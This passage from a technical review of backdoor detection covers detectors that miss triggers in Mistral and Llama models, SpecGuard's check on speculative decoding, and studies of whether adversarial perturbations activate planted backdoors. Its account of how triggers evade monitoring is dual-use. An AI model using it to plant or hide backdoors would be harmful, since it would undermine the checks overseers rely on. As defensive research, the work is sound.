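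SciQ had a second, unintended shift. In the version Johnston and colleagues used, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A detector fitted to the easy questions therefore had hardly any examples of the model correctly answering "false". This probably contributed to the failure on SciQ but cannot fully explain it, because the answers in Population flipped just as completely and the best detector there still reached 0.99 on Mistral.

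EleutherAI also tried a mechanistic method, attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's output would change if some internal activations were replaced. On NLI, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.91 when computed on these estimated effects and 0.57 when computed on the activations themselves. But in a short summary of the project, EleutherAI reports that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

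### When the anomaly leaves activations close to normal

A detector of unusual inputs can also miss a trigger that barely disturbs the activations. Johnston and colleagues ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model than Mistral 7B. Averaged over detectors, the AUROC for Population fell from 0.91 on Mistral to 0.49 on Llama, and for Hemisphere from 0.80 to 0.52. On most of the arithmetic sets, the detectors did as well on Llama as on Mistral, or better.

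This is partly because Llama did not learn every quirk. On the hard questions in Hemisphere, NLI and SciQ, it did not distinguish properly between Alice and Bob, so there was little to detect. But it did learn the quirk in Population, and the best detector still reached only 0.58 there. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect.

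What predicted success was how far apart the two kinds of prompt lay in activation space. EleutherAI measured this separation as

S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / tr(Σ),

the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance of all test activations. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well with S below 0.01, and few that did badly with S above 0.1, SciQ being a notable exception. The separation in the activations was only weakly related to the separation in the model's outputs. A large change in behaviour can therefore come with a small change in activations, and a detector of unusual activations responds to the latter.

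Image classifiers show the same problem. Fu and colleagues trained a novelty detector on clean inputs, using three summary measures of the size of each input's features, and tested it on eleven backdoored networks. It flagged fewer than one clean input in 200, but in seven of the networks it missed at least 94% of the triggered inputs, including every face with the trigger sunglasses. This may be partly because the detector passed any input that looked normal for at least one class, and a backdoor can give an image features typical of the target class.

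For a second check, Fu and colleagues trained a new classifier on the network's features, using only clean data, and flagged an input when the new classifier and the network disagreed. This check missed 0.16% of the faces with sunglasses but flagged about 12% of the clean faces. Even together, the two checks missed 79% of traffic signs with the Gotham filter. Training a detector on more varied clean data does not necessarily make it worse at finding triggers. After Fu and colleagues added random noise to the clean data and retrained both checks, the filter's success rate against the defended network fell from 70% to 8%, with no loss of accuracy on clean signs. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the same step lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

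Whether an input is close to normal also depends on how one measures distance. Xian and colleagues tested the SSBA attack on a set of German traffic signs. A detector that used plain distance, ignoring the covariance, had an AUROC of 0.22, so it usually scored triggered images as *more* normal than clean ones. With the covariance included, the AUROC was 0.99, probably because SSBA moves the activations only a short way, but in a direction in which the activations of clean signs hardly vary.

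### Why a guaranteed false positive rate lapses under shift

Xian and colleagues set their threshold by conformal calibration, which can guarantee a false positive rate without assuming anything about the shape of the data's distribution. The guarantee does require the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition.

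In the simplest version, a defender scores 999 clean inputs and sets the threshold at the 950th-lowest score. If a new clean input is exchangeable with the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, barring ties. Only the top 50 places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, however good or bad the detector is. Xian and colleagues add a safety margin, which makes the 5% limit hold with high probability for the particular calibration set the defender drew.

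Under shift, the places in the ranking are no longer equally likely. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that evening falls and the average activations of clean images move from (0, 0) to (4, 0), two standard deviations along the brightness axis. The spread around the average and the threshold of 5.99 stay the same. The false positive rate rises from 5% to about 42%. Adding more daytime images to the calibration set would only make the daytime rate more precise.

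Xian and colleagues found that false positive rates matched the guaranteed limits for ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and on the traffic signs, which confirms the theorem where its assumption holds. The guarantee can also stop applying without any rise in false alarms. In *IDEA* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, the alarm rate stayed at or below its target under six harmless changes to the screenshots.

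Raising the threshold is a poor remedy, because any threshold high enough to pass the night image in the example also passes the triggered one. Widening the trusted set works better. If the defender adds dark and overexposed images, so that the variance of the first activation rises from 4 to 16 while its average stays at zero, the night image scores only 2.25 and the triggered image still scores 9. This works because the shift and the trigger point in different directions, but it requires the defender to anticipate the shift.

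Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, recommend rolling calibration, which means updating the baseline as traffic changes. Their detector is for language-model services that use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes words (strictly, tokens) and the large served model accepts or rejects them. An active backdoor pulls the served model away from what the draft model predicts, so the share of accepted tokens usually drops. Wen and colleagues prove that the expected drop is at least

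TV(clean, triggered) − 2·TV(clean, draft),

where TV is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. "Clean" and "triggered" refer to the served model's predictions without and with the trigger.

Suppose the trigger changes the served model's predictions by 0.7. If the two models normally differ by 0.2, the acceptance rate is 80% on clean prompts and falls by at least 30 percentage points when the backdoor activates. On an unfamiliar topic, the models might normally differ by 0.4. The clean acceptance rate is then 60%, which can look like an attack when compared with the old baseline, and the formula no longer guarantees any drop when the backdoor activates. Rolling calibration corrects the baseline but does not restore that guarantee, and it works only if nearly all recent traffic is clean.

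Wen and colleagues' main tests pair each clean prompt with a triggered version of the same prompt, so differences in content cannot explain the result. Distribution shift needs a separate test because the pairing does not test clean prompts on a topic missing from the calibration data.

Model scanners also depend on the defender's data. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DistScan, a scanner for models that find and label objects in pictures. DistScan runs a model on clean images, counts how often it predicts each class before it discards duplicate detections, and compares these frequencies with those in the training data. It treats a large difference as evidence of a backdoor, but the wrong choice of clean images can make the comparison less reliable. For Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions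 of a picture and then classifies each one, DistScan correctly classified 96% of models as clean or backdoored when the clean images were crops of single objects from the PASCAL VOC dataset. Accuracy fell to 68% with full scenes from the same dataset, where guessing gives 50%. For YOLOv5, which learns its classes from full images, accuracy was higher with full scenes (100%) than with crops (89%).

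## How an adversarial perturbation toward the target class can act as a trigger

An adversarial perturbation aimed at the target class may move a model's activations in the same direction as the backdoor trigger does. If it does, the image activates the backdoor even though nobody has applied the attacker's trigger. This makes it a harder case than bad light or an unfamiliar topic, which usually moves activations in a direction that has little to do with the backdoor. Whether a detector should flag the image depends on how the perturbation works, and the prediction alone is not enough to determine that.

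### Targeted PGD, step by step

Projected gradient descent needs an image x, a chosen class t and access to the network's weights. It uses the loss L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to class t. If the network gives a frog image a 0.1% chance of being an airplane, the loss toward "airplane" is 6.9. At 90% it is only 0.1. The attack repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient, which tells for each colour value in the image whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
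2. Move every colour value by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Any value that has moved more than ε from its original returns to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid range returns to the nearest valid one.

As a formula, with Π for the projection and k for the step number,

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α·sign(∇L(xₖ, t))).

An untargeted attack instead raises the loss of the correct class, so it tends to end in whichever wrong class is nearest.

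Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, used typical settings of 20 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. A colour value that starts at 120 can fall to 112 in four steps, but no further. During the remaining steps, values can reverse direction as the gradient changes.

Such small changes can flip a prediction because they add up. Suppose each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image changes the airplane score by 0.001 per brightness step. Moving every value eight steps in whichever direction raises the score would add almost 25 points, whereas random changes of the same size would typically move the score by less than half a point.

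Some researchers instead limit the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. This allows large changes to a few pixels. For example, turning nine mid-grey pixels white gives an ℓ2 norm of only 2.6, but it changes each of their colour values by about 127/255, far more than a budget of 8/255 allows.

### Why the target class is special

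In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) point out that a triggered image is an adversarial example, meaning a changed image that the network misclassifies. A backdoored network can therefore be made to assign almost every image to the target class by adding the trigger, and no such change has been planted for the other classes. If the trigger fits within the perturbation budget, projected gradient descent (PGD) could in principle find it.

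A perturbation limited to 8/255 is often too small to reproduce the trigger. The blended cartoon and the white square both require larger changes, so the search can produce at most a faint trace of either. But the perturbation may still work without the trigger's pixels. Training has given the network an internal feature that responds to the trigger, and other pixel changes may activate the same feature.

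The last layer of a classifier turns the features h into class scores by computing Wh + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The backdoor direction d is the average shift in h that the trigger causes. Abad and colleagues report that Wd has a large positive entry for the target class and small entries for the others. A pixel change that moves the features along d therefore raises the score of the target class, airplane, and barely changes the score of another class, such as frog.

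They also took a network with a white-square backdoor and moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along d without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the shift was six-tenths of the one the trigger causes, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. The feature clearly outweighs the content of the image. The experiment didn't include a clean network for comparison, though, and moving a frog's features far enough towards those of an average airplane would presumably make a clean network answer "airplane" too.

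Many different pixel changes can cause the same shift, because the network compresses its input. The ResNet-18 network in these experiments reduces 3,072 colour values to 512 features. If that reduction were linear, at least 2,560 independent pixel changes would leave the features unchanged, and adding any of them to the trigger would produce a different image with the same effect. Real networks are not linear, so this number is only a rough guide to how much freedom the search has.

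Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) used this effect as a defence in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. They planted backdoor-like "trapdoors" in their own models and flagged inputs whose activations resembled those of a trapdoor. This detected adversarial examples from standard attacks, including PGD, with high accuracy, so searches toward a protected class tended to end at the planted feature. Attacks designed against trapdoors weakened the defence, so a search can also be steered away from that feature.

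An optimiser cannot find every planted backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that only someone with a secret key can activate, whereas anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial weakness. A gradient search without the key would have to reach the target class without activating the backdoor.

### Three routes to the same prediction

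Suppose the network's airplane score is its ordinary evidence for an airplane plus ten times a backdoor feature, which the full trigger sets to 1. The frog score stays at 8, so the network answers "airplane" whenever the airplane score is above 8.

| Frog image | Ordinary airplane evidence | Backdoor feature | Airplane score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With the trigger | 1 | 1 | 11 |
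| Perturbed: faint copy of the trigger | 1 | 0.8 | 9 |
| Perturbed: alternative trigger | 1 | 0.8 | 9 |
| Perturbed: unrelated route | 9 | 0 | 9 |

All three perturbations produce the same prediction with the same score, but they need different tests.

An adversarial perturbation toward the target class can contain a visible copy of the trigger. *Adversarial examples are useful too!* (Borji, 2020) shows this with handwritten digits. Borji stamped a small C-shaped patch on 2,000 images of one digit, such as 8, relabelled them as another, such as 9, and fine-tuned a clean network on the result. He then computed targeted adversarial images for every digit and averaged those that the network assigned to each class. The average for 9 showed the patch in its usual corner, while the same region stayed dark in the average from the clean network. When the patch's position varied during training, C-shapes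 appeared all over the average. The perturbations were large, from 0.1 to 0.9 of the full brightness range, which left room for the patch to appear. The averages were unclear for a trigger that blended a faint second digit into the image, but that backdoor hardly worked.

An **alternative trigger** activates the planted feature with different pixels from the original trigger, so testing for one requires examining the network's internal features. The term comes from Abad and colleagues, who compare an image's shift in features with the backdoor direction. This comparison is necessary because their formal definition requires only that most of the changed images be classified as the target class. At one point they also define the "backdoor region" as all features that the network assigns to that class. If the target class is airplane, this would include the features of every correctly classified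 photograph of an airplane. They acknowledge that a high success rate alone does not show that a perturbation uses the backdoor. Their definition does not cover alignment with the backdoor direction, which they measure separately.

**An unrelated route** exploits a weakness that the network would have had without the backdoor. A clean twin has no backdoor, so any perturbation that makes it output "airplane" uses an unrelated route. This shows that such routes exist, but not that a given perturbation of the backdoored network used one. To test that perturbation, the same image can be run through the clean twin. If the twin also outputs "airplane", the perturbation did not need the backdoor. If it outputs "frog", the result is ambiguous, because ordinary adversarial examples often fail on a second network too.

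Real perturbations can mix these routes. In the example, an image with ordinary evidence of 5 and a backdoor feature of 0.4 also scores 9, and neither part would be enough alone. Such an image has no obvious label, because a copy of the trigger or an alternative trigger is a positive for a backdoor detector, while an unrelated route is a negative. A test set of "adversarial negatives" that includes the target class may therefore contain many mislabeled images. One remedy is to leave that class out of the test set.

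### Visible trigger patterns in a smoothed classifier

Sun and colleagues looked for triggers in photographs, assuming they had a backdoored model and some test images but knew neither the trigger nor the training data. Their first networks distinguished two ImageNet classes, pandas and airplanes, with airplane as the target class. The trigger was a 30-by-30-pixel patch showing either random colours or Hello Kitty.

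They turned each network into a smoothed classifier before attacking it. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a separate denoising network, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Tiny perturbations rarely change that answer, so a successful attack has to make larger changes, which tend to look like something a person can recognise. The PGD attack ran for 100 steps and averaged the gradient over 16 noisy copies at each step.

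The attack was untargeted, but in a network with two classes the only wrong answer for a panda is "airplane". The budgets were ℓ2 lengths of 20 and 60. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, measured an average length of 25 for a coloured patch of this size, so a budget of 20 is slightly too small for the trigger itself and 60 is more than twice the length required. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 20 would still change every colour value by about 13 steps out of 255, compared with the usual limit of eight.

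The perturbed panda images contained dense spots of colour that mostly matched the trigger's colours. Such spots were much rarer with a clean network. The colours did not match when the trigger was random noise. The spots also did not reproduce the trigger's layout, so most of them were partway between a copy of the trigger and an alternative trigger.

To test whether the spots worked as triggers, a person cut a patch out of a perturbed image, or picked its main colour, and pasted a 30-by-30 patch onto other test images. In a five-class network, the best such patch sent 89% of images to the target class, compared with 73% for the original trigger and 11% for patches cropped at random from the same perturbed images. Patches made by the same procedure on clean ImageNet networks caused few errors. This makes it unlikely that the effective patches were ordinary adversarial patches, which can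 fool any network.

Sun and colleagues repeated the attack on TrojAI, a public collection of clean and backdoored classifiers whose exact triggers they did not know. They sampled 20 backdoored classifiers from each of four rounds, excluding those with photo-filter triggers. Average success fell from 98.8% in the first round to 82.2% in the fourth, as the backdoors became more complex. The clean control was less convincing here because the two clean classifiers they show, though they classified more than half of the patched images correctly, could still have made many errors.

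The visible patterns depended on the method's smoothing step. Perturbations of the same size showed only vague traces of the trigger when computed on the original network, and no obvious pattern when computed with smoothing but without the denoiser. In a small user study, 15 people tried to sort 50 TrojAI classifiers into clean and poisoned. The five who worked with smoothed adversarial images were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for the five who had ordinary adversarial images and 52% for the five who had maps of influential pixels.

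Patches that participants built from the ordinary images still sent 80% of images to the target class in poisoned classifiers, compared with 5% in clean ones. Ordinary perturbations apparently carried information about the backdoor, though it was harder to see. The study provides little evidence about the standard PGD images in most detector tests, which use smaller budgets. It also covered only patch triggers, and a person had to choose each patch.

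Sun and Kolter used a method closer to the standard attack. To reconstruct unknown triggers, they ran targeted PGD on a single photograph, with ℓ2 budgets of 5 and 10, and added the resulting perturbation to other photographs. One of their networks had 1,000 ImageNet classes and a nine-pixel trigger in the top left corner. On average, a perturbation computed without smoothing moved 84% of the other images to the target class, and one computed with smoothing moved 99.5%. The trigger has an ℓ2 norm of about 3, so it fits within either budget, and the search with smoothing put high-contrast pixels in the correct corner.

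Smoothed perturbations toward ordinary classes barely worked on other images, so the target class was unusual. Sun and Kolter made that comparison only with smoothing, so the 84% result, obtained without smoothing, has no control. Smoothing also worked better without a denoiser in their tests, whereas the earlier study had found that no pattern was visible without one.

### Backdoors and universal perturbations

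A perturbation that also works on images other than the one it came from resembles the universal perturbations that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compare with backdoors, since both add evidence for a class to the image. Because a trigger is also a change to the image, a proof that no change below a certain size alters a model's predictions also rules out every trigger below that size.

A pattern that sends many images to one class need not involve a backdoor, because universal perturbations also exist for clean networks. The pattern's size is a better clue. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor in an ImageNet network that a single pixel activates with 99% success, and they list small universal patterns as something that backdoors offer and ordinary adversarial attacks do not. An attacker can make size less informative by training the model to resist small patches other than the trigger.

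This likeness does not hold for other kinds of backdoor. Semantic triggers and physical ones, such as a toy placed in front of the camera, are not small changes to pixels. Some backdoors also have no single target class to aim PGD at, because the wrong answer depends on the image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, for example, trained a network to read two-digit numbers, with one trigger that makes it add the digits and another that makes it multiply them, so an image of 73 gives 10 or 21.

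### Planted features and natural ones

If a trigger is just another feature that the model uses as evidence, perhaps nothing distinguishes it from features that were already in the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell the two apart without assumptions about the data or the attack. They conclude that every defence makes such assumptions, often without stating them.

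To support this, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet. The edited pictures are fairly plausible and keep their correct labels, but a network trained on them is more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appears. They also show that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a network trained on unmodified ImageNet predict "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, deer antlers have a similar effect.

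Other evidence also suggests that clean data can produce trigger-like features. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) constructed patterns that fooled three clean ImageNet networks and found that they also worked on networks with other architectures, which suggests that the shared dataset is an important cause. A perturbation that exploits such a feature would transfer between images and behave much like a trigger, but it would be unrelated to any backdoor that an attacker had planted.

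The argument of Khaddaj and colleagues is sound in a narrow sense, since a dataset of cats in hats does not record who put the hats there. But they illustrate the claim instead of proving it, and it concerns the search for poisoned training images, not the inspection of one input at run time. The argument is also much weaker if the defender knows a little more. A network trained on an earlier copy of the dataset would not associate hats with cats but would still respond to tennis balls. Trusting that earlier copy is itself an assumption about the data, which fits their general point, but it is a far weaker assumption than knowing what all natural images look like.

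Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is the average output (here, how confidently the model gives the training label) on images with the feature, when k of the training images contain it. Strength is thus the effect of one more example. To estimate it, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set, for each of eight attack settings.

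In one setting, with 5% poisoning, the method failed at first because the backdoor was too easy to learn. Even half the data contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The blended trigger in the running example saturates in the same way. Each extra poisoned image adds about 0.09 percentage points to the success rate between 50 and 500 images, but only 0.001 between 500 and 5,000. Khaddaj and colleagues solved the problem by training on 30% of the data instead of half. Their search then ranked poisoned images above clean ones with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96 across the eight settings.

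A natural feature could be stronger than the planted one, and the method would then flag images containing that feature instead of the poisoned ones. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because the natural feature would be a more effective trigger, so they see no reason for a defence to favour removing the planted one. That is reasonable if the goal is to remove whatever an attacker could exploit, but if the goal is to find out whether anyone tampered with the data, flagging images because they contain a natural feature such as tennis balls is a false positive.

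## Whether adversarial examples use the planted backdoor

A perturbation that moves an image into the target class may copy the trigger, activate the planted feature in another way, or exploit a weakness unrelated to the backdoor. Researchers have tried to find out which happens by counting how often perturbed images end up in the target class and by comparing the perturbation's effects inside the model with the trigger's. The results conflict, partly because neither measurement isolates the backdoor.

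### Where untargeted attacks end up

The simplest experiment is to run an untargeted attack on a backdoored network and count how often it predicts each wrong class. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) did this with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. A clean network's wrong answers were spread about evenly across the classes. Networks with a WaNet backdoor classified more than 40% of the perturbed images as the backdoor's target class.

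Mu and colleagues used each of the ten classes as the target in turn, and the most common wrong answer changed with the target every time. This rules out one class attracting most perturbed images regardless of the target. They also tested backdoors that send each image to the next class in the list instead of to one fixed class, and the most common wrong answer was again the one the trigger would have produced.

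Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, extended this work and found the same tendency with other attack algorithms and ways of limiting the perturbation. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent replication. *ABDP*, by Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, provides some outside support by using untargeted attacks to work out which class a backdoor targets.

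Abad and colleagues found the opposite in their work on alternative triggers. They ran untargeted PGD on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the target class was among the least common wrong predictions. For WaNet, only 1.03% of the images were classified as the target class, compared with about 10% if the predictions had been spread evenly.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes each patch as a separate unit, called a token. The paper attacked networks from the BackdoorBench collection using PGD at 8/255, with five steps from each clean image. The table gives the share of 3,200 perturbed images that were classified as the target class when 10% of the training data was poisoned. The two triggers not yet described are TrojanNN,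 a visible patch, and BPP, which slightly coarsens the image's colours.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, for comparison | about 10% | about 1% | about 0.5% |
| White-square patch (BadNets) | 20% | 7.6% | not tested |
| Blended picture | 19% | 0.2% | not tested |
| TrojanNN | 18% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| WaNet | 38% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
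| SSBA | 16% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| BPP | 21% | 41.5% | not tested |

Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples tend to be classified as the backdoor's target class mainly on datasets with few classes. The blended trigger fits that pattern, but the share of examples assigned to the target class was twice as large for BPP on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and SSBA's share was highest on the dataset with the most classes. A smaller share also counts as high when there are more classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, even TrojanNN's 3.1% is about six times what an even spread across the 200 classes would give.

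A share above the even spread need not come from the backdoor either. On CIFAR-100, the BadNets and WaNet networks assigned similar shares of images to some classes that no attacker had chosen. On CIFAR-10, the shares for the blended trigger, SSBA and TrojanNN stayed between 16% and 21% whether the attacker had poisoned 1% or 10% of the data. The target was always class 0, airplane, and a clean vision transformer might also label about a fifth of perturbed images as airplanes. WaNet looks different because its share rose with the poisoning rate, from 11% at 1% poisoning to 35% at 5% and 38% at 10%.

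### Why the counts differ

Part of the explanation lies in how an untargeted attack chooses its direction. The attack raises the loss L = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. If z_j is the network's score for class j, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = Σ p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y),

summed over all the wrong classes j. Each wrong class therefore pulls on the image in proportion to the probability it already has. Suppose the network gives a frog image a 1% chance of being a deer and a 0.01% chance of being an airplane. "Airplane" then pulls as hard as "deer" only if its score, relative to the frog score, responds 100 times as steeply to changes in the pixels. As "deer" gains probability its pull grows, so an early lead tends to last.

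A targeted attack doesn't have this problem, because it raises the airplane score from the first step. On the WaNet networks of Abad and colleagues, targeted PGD moved 99% of images into the target class, while untargeted PGD with the same budget moved 1%. They give a similar explanation, that for most images the nearest class boundary is not that of the target class. They add that a low untargeted count is therefore not evidence that a network lacks a backdoor.

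This explains how the count can be low, but not why Mu and colleagues found a high one. One possible reason is perturbation size. Mu and colleagues chose different attack settings for each type of backdoor, whereas Abad and colleagues kept the same budget and number of steps throughout. A larger budget lets the attack move past the nearest boundary and possibly reach the target class.

The networks also differed. Mu and colleagues' networks classified about 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their WaNet trigger worked on 99.5% of images. Abad and colleagues adapted networks already trained on ImageNet, which reached 79% accuracy, and their WaNet trigger worked on only 60%. A less accurate network probably has more images close to an ordinary class boundary, so an untargeted attack would be more likely to cross that boundary instead of moving towards the backdoor's target class. The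 weak trigger cannot be the whole explanation, because the white-square trigger in the same study worked on 97% of images and its target class was not favoured either.

Chance in training may matter as much as any of these factors. Karayalçin and colleagues tested three SSBA networks on Tiny-ImageNet. With 5% poisoning, 3.8% of perturbed images were classified as the target class, and with 10% poisoning, 69.5% were, although the trigger itself worked on about 99% of images in both networks. For BPP on CIFAR-10, the share was 32% at 1% poisoning, 59% at 5% and 21% at 10%. With only one network per setting, nobody can tell how much of this variation comes from the poisoning rate and how much from the training run. Since such similar networks differ this much, it is less surprising that studies of a few networks each got conflicting results.

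### What the success of targeted PGD leaves open

Abad and colleagues also counted how often targeted PGD reached the target class, here in ResNet-18 networks with a budget of 8/255:

| Dataset | White-square patch | Blended picture | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 97% | 99% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 73% | 83% | 7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 34% | 92% | 51% | 11% |

They take the high rates as evidence that backdoor training makes alternative triggers easy to find. To support this, they would need to run the same attack on clean networks, but they report only those networks' accuracy and the effect of the trigger, which was close to chance. That confirms that the trigger does nothing without a backdoor, but it does not measure how easily PGD can find other perturbations that produce class 0. Perturbations of this size easily fool ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks,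 so the attack might well have reached 98% on a clean network too.

Comparing the columns partly makes up for the missing control, since they share a dataset, architecture and target class and differ only in the backdoor. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 92% of images when the network had the blended backdoor and 34% when it had the white-square one. The type of backdoor therefore seems to matter, but without a clean network we can't tell whether the blended backdoor made the target class easier to reach or the white-square one made it harder.

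The success rate of targeted PGD also does not track the strength of the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, targeted PGD succeeded on 99% of images against the WaNet network, whose trigger worked on 60%, but on only 22% against the input-aware network, whose trigger worked on 88%. The input-aware trigger distorts the image heavily, so a budget of 8/255 is probably too small to imitate it. That alone would not stop PGD from reaching the target class through ordinary adversarial changes that don't use the backdoor. Training the network together with a trigger generator may also have made it more resistant to small changes in general. With a budget of 32/255, PGD's success rate against the input-aware network rose to 94%.

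To make sure that a perturbation uses the backdoor, Abad and colleagues designed a feature-guided attack. It maximises

J(x) = ln p_t + β·(h(x)·d),

where p_t is the probability of the target class, h(x) is the list of features, d is the backdoor direction, and β sets how strongly the attack favours movement along d. Across four backdoors and three datasets, with ResNet-18 and a budget of 32/255, this attack never succeeded more often than ordinary targeted PGD, although it ran for 200 steps instead of 20. Knowing the backdoor direction thus gave no visible advantage. Either PGD finds that direction unaided, or other routes work just as well.

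### Comparing a perturbation with the backdoor direction

To separate these possibilities, researchers examine how the perturbation changes the network's activations. The backdoor direction at a given layer is

r = (1/n) Σ (h(xᵢ with trigger) − h(xᵢ)),

where h stands for the activations and n for the number of clean images. (The direction d is the same vector scaled to length 1.) An adversarial perturbation of image x causes its own change, v = h(x perturbed) − h(x). Their cosine similarity is

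cos(v, r) = v·r / (‖v‖ ‖r‖),

which is 1 if the two changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores how large the changes are. If a perturbation activates the backdoor by the same mechanism as the trigger, the cosine should be high.

There is good evidence that r plays a causal role in the backdoor, rather than being just a by-product of the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues added r to the activations of clean images at every token, which switched an average of 94% of the images to the target class. They then changed the weights so that no layer could write along r. Across 33 networks, this reduced the trigger's average success rate from 98% to 7%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

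A cosine is hard to interpret without a comparison group. In the first layer of the CIFAR-100 network with the blended backdoor, the average cosine was 0.35 for perturbed images that reached the target class and 0.51 for those that did not. Both values seem high, although hardly any images reached the class. Early activations may vary mainly along a few directions, which would make many unrelated changes look alike. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore compared images that reached the target class with images that did not. The table gives average cosines at 10% poisoning for a middle layer and the last layer they measured.

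| Network | Middle layer: reached target | Middle layer: did not | Last layer: reached target | Last layer: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPP, CIFAR-100 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.72 | −0.18 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| SSBA, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| White-square patch, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| TrojanNN, CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

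In the first three networks, images that reached the target class had already moved along the backdoor direction by the middle of the network. In the two networks with patch triggers, such images had moved no further along it than the other images until near the end. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that PGD can exploit a backdoor whose trigger is faint enough to fit within PGD's budget. But a faint trigger is not enough. SSBA's trigger is also nearly invisible on CIFAR-100, and only two of 3,200 images reached the target class there.

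The low values for patch triggers may also result from how they were measured. Karayalçin and colleagues measured only the class token, an extra token that gathers information from the whole picture for the final answer. In the same networks, information about visible triggers reached this token later than information about faint ones. A perturbation could therefore activate a patch backdoor through the other tokens in the middle layers without the measurement detecting it.

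The cosines also show why the counts are a poor measure of backdoor use. With WaNet on CIFAR-10, 38% of perturbed images reached the target class, but their cosines in the middle layer averaged only 0.21 and varied widely (standard deviation 0.49). Some of these images probably used the backdoor and many did not. On CIFAR-100, only 4% reached the target class, but their average cosine was 0.72. A plausible explanation is that, with ten classes, images can reach "airplane" in many ways without the backdoor, whereas with 100 classes few images reach the target class unless the backdoor helps.

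### Movement toward the backdoor or toward the class

A high cosine could instead arise because both changes contain evidence for airplanes. The trigger makes the network output "airplane", so r must contain some of what the network uses as evidence for that class. Any successful perturbation must add such evidence too, so the two changes can point in similar directions even if the perturbation doesn't use the backdoor.

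The broad "backdoor region" of Abad and colleagues also contains the features of real airplanes, so it is hard to tell whether an attack that reaches it uses the planted backdoor or only moves toward the airplane class. They found that targeted PGD and their feature-guided attack had similar alignment with d, and concluded that both reach a large backdoor region. The feature-guided attack's alignment is not evidence for this, because the attack maximises it. PGD's alignment could equally mean that both attacks move toward the airplane class.

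The earlier evidence of shared neurons has the same weakness. Mu and colleagues measured the distance between adversarial and triggered images in the network's feature space. For WaNet, the average distance was 15.9 for adversarial images made on the backdoored network and 48.1 for those made on a clean one. Niu and colleagues found a similar gap. But adversarial images made on the backdoored network are often classified as the target class, as triggered images are, while those made on the clean network are spread over all the classes. Images with the same predicted class tend to have similar features anyway. In a plot by Mu and colleagues, the genuine images of the target class lie close to the triggered and adversarial ones.

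Mu and colleagues also offer a proof for a linear classifier with a fixed additive trigger. If P is the trigger pattern, ℓ the number of poisoned images, K the number of classes and τ the margin by which the classifier separates clean images, then the share of the perturbation's length that lies along P is at least

(√2 − 1)·A / √((√2 − 1)²·A² + (A + c)²), with A = ℓ|P|² and c = √2·K/(e^τ + K).

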